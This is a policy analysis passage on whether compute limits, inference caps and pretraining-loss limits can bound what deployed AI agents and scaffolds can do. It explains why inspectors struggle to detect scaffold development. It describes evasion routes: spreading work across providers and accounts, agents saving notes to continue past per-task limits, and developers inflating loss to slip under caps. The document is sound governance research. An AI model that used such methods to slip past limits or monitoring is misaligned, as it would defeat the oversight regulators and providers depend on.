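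Remote laboratories face weaker legal requirements than DNA suppliers. The November policy's screening duties apply to businesses that provide synthetic DNA or synthesizers, not to laboratories that only run experiments for others. A remote laboratory may have to follow the purchasing rules if it receives federal research money, and laws on dangerous pathogens still apply to it. But the United States appears to have no general requirement that remote laboratories check their customers.

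Further automation could also remove an informal safeguard. In the Ginkgo experiment, staff bought the ingredients and loaded them into the machines, so they could have noticed an unusual request. If robots take over that work too, the company will have to build the check into its software or assign someone to do it.

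## What scaffold development leaves for an inspector to see

Proposals for international AI agreements rely heavily on controlling compute, partly because large training runs leave physical evidence that an inspector can check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make this control possible: training needs equipment that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the number of operations can be measured. Scaffold development needs hardly any of the equipment that makes training detectable.

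### Chips, buildings, power and heat

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Because so few companies are involved, an agreement could track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total.

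A data centre's appearance depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Far more cooling than a building of its size normally has |
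| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container |

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about a month. A facility of that size is also roughly the smallest that satellites can find reliably. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all of those above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. A developer could do the same training run with 1,000 chips in nine or ten months, in a building unlikely to attract attention. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar point about underwater data centres.

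Training also uses power unusually steadily. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a constant 150 kilowatts, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Infrared cameras can detect the heat. Software inside a cloud provider's network can recognise AI training from power draw, network traffic and processor activity. It has done so with 95% accuracy, though Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

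Dense networking is another sign of a training run, because the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Newer training methods that need less communication are making dense networking a less reliable sign.

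A person writing a scaffold needs a laptop, which uses some tens of watts, and an ordinary internet connection, since even a history of 200,000 tokens is only about a megabyte of text. The model runs in the provider's data centre along with everyone else's requests, so an inspector can't tell from the building's power use or heat that one customer is developing a scaffold.

### A program smaller than a photograph

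The minimal agent described earlier has a core of about 100 lines, plus a little more code to connect it to a model, run its commands and start it up, according to its developers on PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page. Barbaste and colleagues put the full source tree at around 5,000 lines. The 59.1-kilobyte source package downloads in about a twentieth of a second at 10 megabits a second. The agent installs with one command and works with any model.

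Commercial scaffolds can be far larger. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, and a project of that size has employees, managers and years of records that an inspector could examine. But Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in such products handles things like safety, the user interface and connections to other software, and that a more sophisticated loop did not predict better benchmark results. Someone who wants only the capability can leave out most of that extra code.

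A large scaffold is also easy to copy once its source code is exposed. Claude Code's source was exposed in March 2026. A community project then reimplemented its design in two other programming languages, and within days about 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it.

### Traces in providers' logs

An agent that uses a commercial model leaves much better evidence with the provider. Its code stays on the customer's computer, but each request contains the scaffold's instructions, its tool descriptions and the history so far. The provider also knows which account sent the request and how many tokens it used. Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service.

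These records don't last long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could oversee models in use, reports that as of May 2026 OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers could choose to have no content stored. Google kept its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. An inspector who starts looking six months later may find only billing records.

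A developer can also spread the work across providers. According to the mini-swe-agent page, switching at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 improves performance. Switching alone hides little from either company, because both receive the agent's whole history. Dividing a task among separate agents, as the espionage group did, hides much more if each provider sees only one part.

The biggest problem is telling scaffold development apart from ordinary work. A developer improving an agent runs it repeatedly on the same tasks, with small changes to the prompts and tools. If the tasks come from a public benchmark, a provider could recognise them. But companies that build products on language models do the same kind of testing, and so do researchers and students. Repeated attempts at hacking exercises are more suspicious, but people who test their employers' defences make them too.

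Automated scaffold search produces more traffic. The demanding search described earlier would use 600 million tokens in a few hours. That would stand out on a small customer's account but would be invisible in a provider's total traffic, since Google's model APIs were handling nearly that many tokens every second in October 2026.

A developer with open weights can avoid the provider, so no outside company would have a log of the work. For the 10¹¹-parameter model in the earlier example, those 600 million tokens take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A server with eight H100s, running at a third of its peak speed, could process them in about half a day. It would draw roughly 8 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

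### Twenty ways to oversee inference

*Beyond Training* examines this kind of oversight more systematically. Ansari lists twenty mechanisms that operate while a model is in use. Six monitor the model, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven help verify claims about it, for example through signatures showing that nobody has altered a record of its tool calls. The other seven restrict it, for example by filtering its output or limiting how fast a customer can send requests.

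For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Commercial use doesn't mean the technology is good enough for a regulator. For instance, the fifteen include providers' reports on their own capability tests, but no provider offers independent proof that the results are genuine.

Ansari then rated each mechanism against four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers, users and people who modify a model), at three levels of capability. The deployer is whoever runs the model and serves it to others. Selected results show how quickly the protection falls away:

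| Adversary | Adequate mechanisms, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with the resources of a state | 3 |
| Deployer with the resources of a state | 0 |

Against the state deployer, seventeen mechanisms are inadequate and three are partly effective. Nearly all of them depend on an honest company running the model, but a state can run it on its own computers. The three rated partly effective are secure hardware that proves which model produced an answer, signed tool calls, and rate limits. Those ratings look generous for a state that uses a private copy of open weights, because it doesn't need to give anyone else proofs or signatures, or to send its requests through a company that limits them.

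These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms for technical readiness and gave five of them the same rating. The state-deployer result doesn't depend on fine distinctions between ratings, though, because a provider can't log requests it never receives.

The category for people who modify a model is meant to include scaffold builders, but Ansari's analysis of it deals with changes to the weights. Ansari notes that permission checks and sandboxes in the surrounding software can survive such changes unless the adversary also controls that software. A scaffold builder controls it and can leave the checks out. The provider's own filters, account checks and rate limits would still work, as long as the model stays on the provider's computers.

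Ansari also considers which mechanisms an international agreement could use. Ansari rates shared rules for verifying signatures and capability reports highly, because several countries can set up an authority that all of them accept. Ansari rates controls on agents' permissions and sandboxes, the mechanisms closest to the scaffold, as irrelevant to such an agreement, because a treaty can't usefully specify the settings of every deployment.

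### Published code and people who know

Some scaffolds are easy to find because their developers publish them. Inspectors could follow code-sharing sites and research papers to learn which techniques are spreading. But by the time they find a published scaffold, anyone may have a copy, and this monitoring would miss dangerous scaffolds that developers keep secret.

The remaining evidence has to come from people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and concludes that whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects. Governments could offer asylum to informants and their families, or pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out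 over $2 billion since 2010.

A whistleblower has to know about the project and recognise that it is forbidden. A secret training run needs people to obtain chips, run the data centre and prepare the data, and any of them might report it. But one person can write a scaffold, or have a model write it, and colleagues who see the code may think it is a normal programming assistant.

There are also many more people to watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher helped write, proposes tracking and interviewing leading AI researchers. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Those numbers make sense for research on training frontier models, but writing a scaffold takes ordinary programming skills. The relevant group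 is therefore closer to the widest one Scher mentions, which includes all software engineers and numbers in the tens of millions.

For organisations that declare their work, Scher suggests having an AI system review their code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also put monitoring software on employees' computers or require staff to work in secure rooms without personal devices. These measures could reveal a scaffold at a cooperative company. But it would be hard to prove that the company had shown inspectors all of its code, because the missing part could fit in an email. A state that wanted to cheat could also give the scaffold work to an undeclared group.

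### Why algorithmic research is easier to catch

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers many agreements feasible to verify but lists algorithmic progress, which includes better training methods, among the core difficulties. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Scher calls that amount of hardware "effectively undetectable". The scaffold search in the example takes about an eighth as much compute.

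Research on training methods does have a later stage that inspectors might catch. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. They also need a large training run to turn a successful idea into a better model. If inspectors monitor the big data centres, they can review the code for each run and look for unfamiliar methods.

Scaffold development has no such stage, because the developer tests the scaffold on the finished model that will use it, and a version that works is ready immediately. The closest substitute is to screen what models do during inference, but Scher warns that this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips.

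### Export controls on software

Governments could instead try to control the software itself. The closest precedent Scher found for international export controls on a type of software comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their controls on weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 the group added controls on "intrusion software", meaning programs that get around a computer's defences to extract data or change how other programs run. These controls applied mainly to the systems used to create, deliver and command such programs.

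Security researchers objected that the wording also covered tools for testing defences and the sharing of information about newly found weaknesses. The United States proposed strict rules in 2015 and dropped them after this criticism. In 2017 the group added exemptions for people who report weaknesses or respond to attacks, and the United States issued a revised rule in 2021.

A control on scaffolds would have the same problem. Incalmo, the attack layer described earlier, was a tool for testing defences, but a rule could at least define such tools by their specialised functions. A general agent loop has no such functions, so any definition broad enough to include mini-swe-agent would also include nearly every coding assistant on the market.

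Wassenaar's lists also exempt software in the public domain, so similar rules would not cover a scaffold that anyone can download. Export controls apply to transfers between countries, so they would not stop a government from writing a scaffold for its own use. Each Wassenaar member decides which licences to grant, and China is not a member.

Secrecy laws are a stricter alternative. American law classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default, even if a private researcher comes up with it. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect this way because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Physical controls also support nuclear secrecy, since a bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium. A scaffold similarly needs a capable model. A government can restrict access to a model that a company hosts, but it can't take back open weights that people have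 already downloaded.

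## Whether compute can bound what a deployed system can do

Inspectors can't reliably find scaffolds, so a compute limit would have to allow for them in advance. A cap on training compute bounds danger only if every model it permits stays below the dangerous level even with the best possible scaffold, tools and inference budget. Models with less training are usually weaker, but a single permitted model that reaches that level can defeat the cap. By contrast, a threshold that only selects models for closer examination can miss a few and still be useful.

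### How much margin a cap needs

Suppose that a bare model becomes dangerous at a training compute of D, and that the best additions are worth multiplying its training compute by G. (G is the compute-equivalent gain again, this time for the best combination of additions on the most dangerous task.) A model trained with C FLOP then performs like a bare model trained with G × C, so the limit has to satisfy

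cap < D / G

If D is 10²⁶ FLOP, the result depends heavily on G:

| Additions worth | Cap must be below | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times the training compute | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, took about this much |
| 200 times | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | gpt-oss-20b, its smaller sibling, took slightly more |
| 2,000 times | 5 × 10²² FLOP | GPT-3, from 2020, took six times as much |

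Nobody knows which row is right. Davidson and colleagues' overall range of 10 to 100 covers the first row, and some tasks may belong in the last. Testing can't settle this, because each test of a scaffold gives only a lower bound on G, and someone may later build a better scaffold. A regulator can therefore find out from testing that a cap is too high, but can't confirm that it is low enough.

Over time, better training methods lower D and better scaffolds raise G. If D fell threefold and G doubled each year, the safe cap would fall sixfold a year, from 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP after two years.

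The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes such a cap. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². If D is 10²⁶, the prohibition leaves room for additions worth just under 100 times the training compute. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, which should slow the fall in D.

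But DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can already download both. People could keep building scaffolds for them under the treaty. The relevant margin is therefore the one above the largest open-weight model in circulation. That margin is a factor of 20 for gpt-oss-120b and smaller for larger open models.

### Ord's argument from inference

Extra inference is one way to use up that margin. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued in February of that year that rapid growth in inference would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

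effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. In the studies he relied on, the weight, set at 0.7 here, ranges from 0.5 to 1, so the same model might perform like one trained with anything from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

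Ord suggests that someone might use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference. Few people could afford that much for everything they do, but an attacker needs it for only a few tasks. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens, 100,000 times as much is 100 million tokens, the budget AISI already allows on its cyber ranges.

Ord acknowledged from the start that many techniques reach a plateau, where more inference stops helping, but he noted that developers were raising that plateau quickly. OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

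Ord's conclusion was milder in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), which the research group GovAI published in October. He now wrote that inference scaling would "potentially undermine" rules based on training thresholds, and a heading about "breaking" the strategy became one about complicating it. He added that governments need not abandon thresholds, since heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference and the most capable systems will probably still be heavily trained.

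That is a good defence of a threshold as a first filter, but not of a cap. A cap fails if a small model becomes dangerous, even if larger ones are more dangerous. The October version keeps the example of 10²⁴ FLOP performing like 10²⁷. Ord also added a point there that makes the problem worse for a cap: someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks, so inference scaling increases the number of models that would be good enough.

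Both versions suggest a second, lower threshold (perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP) for models with post-training that lets them use a lot of inference compute. Most leading models now have such training, so the lower threshold would soon become the main one.

### How far inference can replace training

Ord's rule draws on work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, published in 2023 as Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They studied several ways to exchange one kind of compute for the other while keeping performance the same:

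| Type of task | Saving in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts do no harm | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

The last row depends on repeated attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand tries, and a test that is easy to run can pick out the success. Without such a test, somebody has to choose among the answers, and the gain from more tries soon levels off. In the coding data that Villalobos and Atkinson used, repeated attempts without a test could reduce the training compute needed by only about a factor of ten.

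They had seen the largest exchange only in coding and formal mathematics, but mentioned that hacking might also allow it, so a factor of 2,000 could be realistic for a dangerous ability. They had low confidence in the estimate because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data, and success on an easier set of maths problems had levelled off.

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on newer models in August 2026, during a fellowship with the team behind the draft treaty. The analysis combined public scores on four benchmarks with estimates of each model's training compute. In every period, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training thresholds remain useful, and that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference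 compute.

The 1.4 figure doesn't match the underlying data. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

It is also a ratio of tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers balance model size and data in the usual way, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.5 times the compute. The saving is smaller for some pairs of models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times the compute of gpt-oss-20b, but the larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. At that ratio, 14 times the tokens take about ten times the compute. Either way, replacing training with inference takes less compute than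 the figure of 25 suggests.

The plateaus are better evidence for a cap, because if they held for every task, they would limit what inference could add. But the token counts appear to cover a whole benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is about 8,000 per question if each ran once. AISI found gains on cyber tasks at budgets thousands of times larger. The token budget at which scores peak has also mostly been rising, and the analysis doesn't cover repeated attempts, which produced the largest exchange in the 2023 work.

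Most importantly for G, the data compare inference budgets rather than scaffolds, so they show how well models answer questions when they think for longer, but not what the same models could do with Incalmo or a laboratory.

### Hooker's broader objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) lists tool use, retrieval, longer context and step-by-step reasoning among the techniques that improve performance a great deal but add little or no training compute. She also argues that risk is a property of the whole system, while a FLOP count describes a single model.

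A product might pass a request through several models in sequence, and the laws Hooker examined didn't specify whether to count the compute of one model or all of them. Counting only one ignores what the models can do together, but counting all of them could push a collection of small, harmless models over the threshold. The laws were equally unclear about agents that use tools or work with other agents.

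Other parts of her case concern training rather than additions. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, though it has 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. Between 2022 and 2024, the best score on a public leaderboard for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. These comparisons overstate the fall in compute, because developers often train small models on far more text, which also takes compute. They are still good evidence that D falls over time.

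Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a fixed percentage of new models, and a risk index that combines several measures. A percentage is a sensible way to allocate a regulator's limited time. But it would catch the same share of models whether all of them were dangerous or none were, so it can't bound what a deployed system can do.

### A cap on inference

If inference can replace training, an obvious response is to limit inference too. None of the training thresholds that Ansari surveyed in EU, American and British policy places any obligation on inference. Aguirre called for hard limits on computation in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), with security features in the hardware to verify them. A later version, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference.

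Under the inference limit, the 10¹¹-parameter model in the earlier example could process 500 million tokens a second, nearly as many as all of Google's model APIs were handling in October 2026. In a fifth of a second, it could use AISI's entire 100-million-token budget for an attack on a cyber range. A limit this high restricts how many agents one system can run at once, but not what a single agent can do. Aguirre's main aim is to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he accepts in *Keep the Future Human* that the limits might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

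A much lower limit on each task would restrict ordinary users as much as attackers. The most expensive Incalmo attack used about as many tokens as the basic agent needed to recreate a program for ProgramBench, so any limit that stopped the attack would also stop much of this legitimate work.

The limit would also need a definition of a task, because work can be split to stay under it. An agent with a memory file can stop at the limit, save its notes and continue in a new session, or several accounts can each do a part.

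In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes a milder rule that would require providers to declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call. Regulators would then know what budget to use in their tests, but the per-call figure would not bound the total, since a scaffold can make hundreds of calls. The paper also says that an agent's total inference can far exceed the compute used to train its model. This can be true across all users, but a single task uses only a tiny fraction of the training compute.

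A fixed inference cap would also weaken each year. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year.

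If the compute needed for a task fell at the same rate as the cost, a task that needs 20 times the permitted inference compute today would fit under the inference cap in less than two years. A training cap would slow this, because some of the savings come from better models, but it would not stop improvements in the software that runs existing models.

FLOP are also a poorer unit for inference than for training. A chip's inference speed depends heavily on its memory and its connections to other chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new index that accounts for both. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, the same amount of compute supports nearly 1.8 times as much agent work a year later.

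### Counting training and inference together

The simplest combined measure adds training and inference compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* uses this sum to study economic output. In its example, a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same for inference, then doubles the inference compute to run twice as many copies and get twice the output. The total rises from 2 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

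A sum works for that purpose but not as a measure of danger. Inference for a single task adds almost nothing to the sum, since 10²⁵ plus 2 × 10¹⁸ is still about 10²⁵. If the sum includes every user's inference, it mostly measures popularity, so a harmless chatbot with a hundred million users would exceed the limit while an attack agent with one user would not.

Adding logarithms instead, as Ord's rule does, gives inference more weight. Suppose a law used Ord's weight of 0.7 and capped effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could use only the normal amount of inference. One trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could use 27 times as much, and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP about 720 times as much.

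These allowances depend heavily on the exchange rate. At Ruiloba Portilla's measured rate of 14 for each order of magnitude, the last model could safely use only about 200 times the normal amount, so the law would have allowed it more than three times the safe amount. The rate also differs between tasks, but a law would have to choose a single rate.

Ord's more basic objection is that a combined threshold makes the same weights legal in one setting and illegal in another, so the regulator has to monitor how people use them. A training threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones, so a regulator can apply it once, when training ends.

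Even an exact combined compute total wouldn't determine what a system can do, because a scaffold can use the same amount of inference in different ways. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares a single chain of reasoning with a search that tries b alternatives at every step. If a task needs m successful steps and the model rarely gets any given step right, the search makes success at each step about b times as likely, which multiplies the chance of completing all m steps by about bᵐ.

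The search can afford fewer steps, however. In very long runs with equal compute, it gets 1/√b as many, which reduces the chance of success by a factor of b^(m/2). The net gain is

bᵐ / b^(m/2) = b^(m/2)

With four alternatives and ten steps, the search is about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as the single chain. When the model is usually right at each step, the single chain is better. This simplified calculation assumes that the system can recognise a successful step, so the figure of 1,000 is only an illustration. But it shows how changing the scaffold can raise G when training and inference compute are fixed.

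Aguirre has the most thorough accounting method. His measure, Output Compute, covers every digital computation that could have affected an answer, including the training of all the models involved. If GPT-5.5 writes a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini, the large model's training counts towards the Output Compute of the small model's answers. The same applies when a model has learned from a larger model's output. This would close the gap left when a small model runs a large model's code.

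However, the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. A programmer who rewrote part of the scaffold could argue that GPT-5.5's training no longer counted. The method also requires a record of where every input came from. An agent may read fifty web pages for one answer, and nobody can say which of them an AI system helped write.

### Code, knowledge and experiments

All of these measures use compute as a sign of how much a computation contributes to the result, but compute is a very poor sign of how much ordinary code contributes. In the invoice example, 4,000 invoices make about eight million pairs. If the 10¹¹-parameter model read and compared every pair, at 100 tokens a pair, it would use 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If it wrote a 2,000-token program to compare them, it would use 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and running the program would add almost nothing. The second method uses 1/400,000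 of the compute and is more reliable.

A strict inference cap would give developers another reason to move work into code in this way. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), an account of a later essay by Hooker, reports that leading laboratories are already adding classical symbolic tools that run on ordinary processors.

A FLOP count is just as uninformative about knowledge. A 300-page manual is roughly 150,000 tokens, which the same model can process with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, excluding attention. A cookery book of that length takes the same compute as a guide to attacking a particular control system. Hooker points out that someone could put sensitive biological data into a long prompt, which would make the model's training compute irrelevant. Retrieval can also supply information that didn't exist during training, such as a report of a software flaw published yesterday.

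The margin calculation fails when an agent has access to a laboratory. If a task depends on a measurement that nobody has made, no bare model can complete it, so D doesn't exist and there is nothing to divide by G. A regulator would instead have to ask whether any permitted model could complete the task with laboratory access. Experiments add no FLOP to the total, so a compute cap doesn't limit how many an agent can order.

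A low enough cap on training compute could still bound what a deployed system can do, because the model has to choose sensible steps and understand the results. Terra and Luna gained nothing from GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffolds on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model from 2024, could already use Incalmo to steal data from 25 databases on an undefended test network. The cap would have to be below Haiku 3.5's training compute to prevent even that attack.

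## Pretraining loss, effective compute and other substitutes for a FLOP count

A FLOP count does not reflect improvements in training methods or scaffolds. Several proposed substitutes measure the results of training instead of the amount of arithmetic. The most prominent is pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models in late 2026.

### How well a model predicts text

To measure loss, a developer takes text that the model has never seen and checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is an average over all the tokens:

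loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

Better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity".

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI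 uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and that model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. An internal OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 by November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range about two and a half months later.

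The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ord worried the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had little held-out text.

### What a limit on loss would require

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He left the first limit and its milestone to be set by an industry standard.

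Developers would first need a common unit for loss. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, two models might predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.86. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.3 for both. That correction is easy, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, which they don't do now.

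They would also need a neutral party to oversee them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble the shared text, but note that Pachocki didn't say who would enforce the limits.

Loss has two advantages over a FLOP count. First, it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, even if the FLOP total stays the same. This matters because most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December. Second, a developer can track loss during pretraining and knows the result before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could take effect before anyone has built an agent around the model.

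### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws study, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that loss "does not depend on" reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures from his post. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

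| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a company. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss can indicate a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum, which a cap would need.

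If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI assumed, the two models' nearly equal losses are unsurprising. The comparison is also more useful in that case, because the pretrained model stays roughly the same while the later training changes. But some of the 15.5-point gain probably comes from o1's extra inference compute.

Pretraining loss has tracked capability only loosely for years. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, although a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Since early 2026 the mismatch has gone the other way. Loss has fallen much faster than before, but capability scores have not accelerated comparably.

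All of this evidence concerns post-training, and none of it tests a scaffold. But a scaffold does not change pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss by giving text to the bare pretrained model and recording its probabilities, without instructions, tools or a loop. GPT-6 Astra therefore had the same pretraining loss in both of the scaffolds that gave it such different scores on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI, even step-by-step reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

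Measuring the loss of the whole system, including its tools, would still miss some gains in capability. Retrieval can improve text prediction, as the 2023 survey of post-training techniques found, but a toolkit for attacking networks would not make a model better at predicting OpenAI's source code.

### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for good text prediction. A developer could change the final stage of pretraining, when the adjustments to the weights normally become smaller, or train the model for a goal other than predicting the next token. Later training could then recover most of the useful ability.

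In an extreme case, a model could give the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be very capable. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would notice something so crude. Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They would find it harder to judge a company that had switched to predicting several tokens at once, because it might have good technical reasons.

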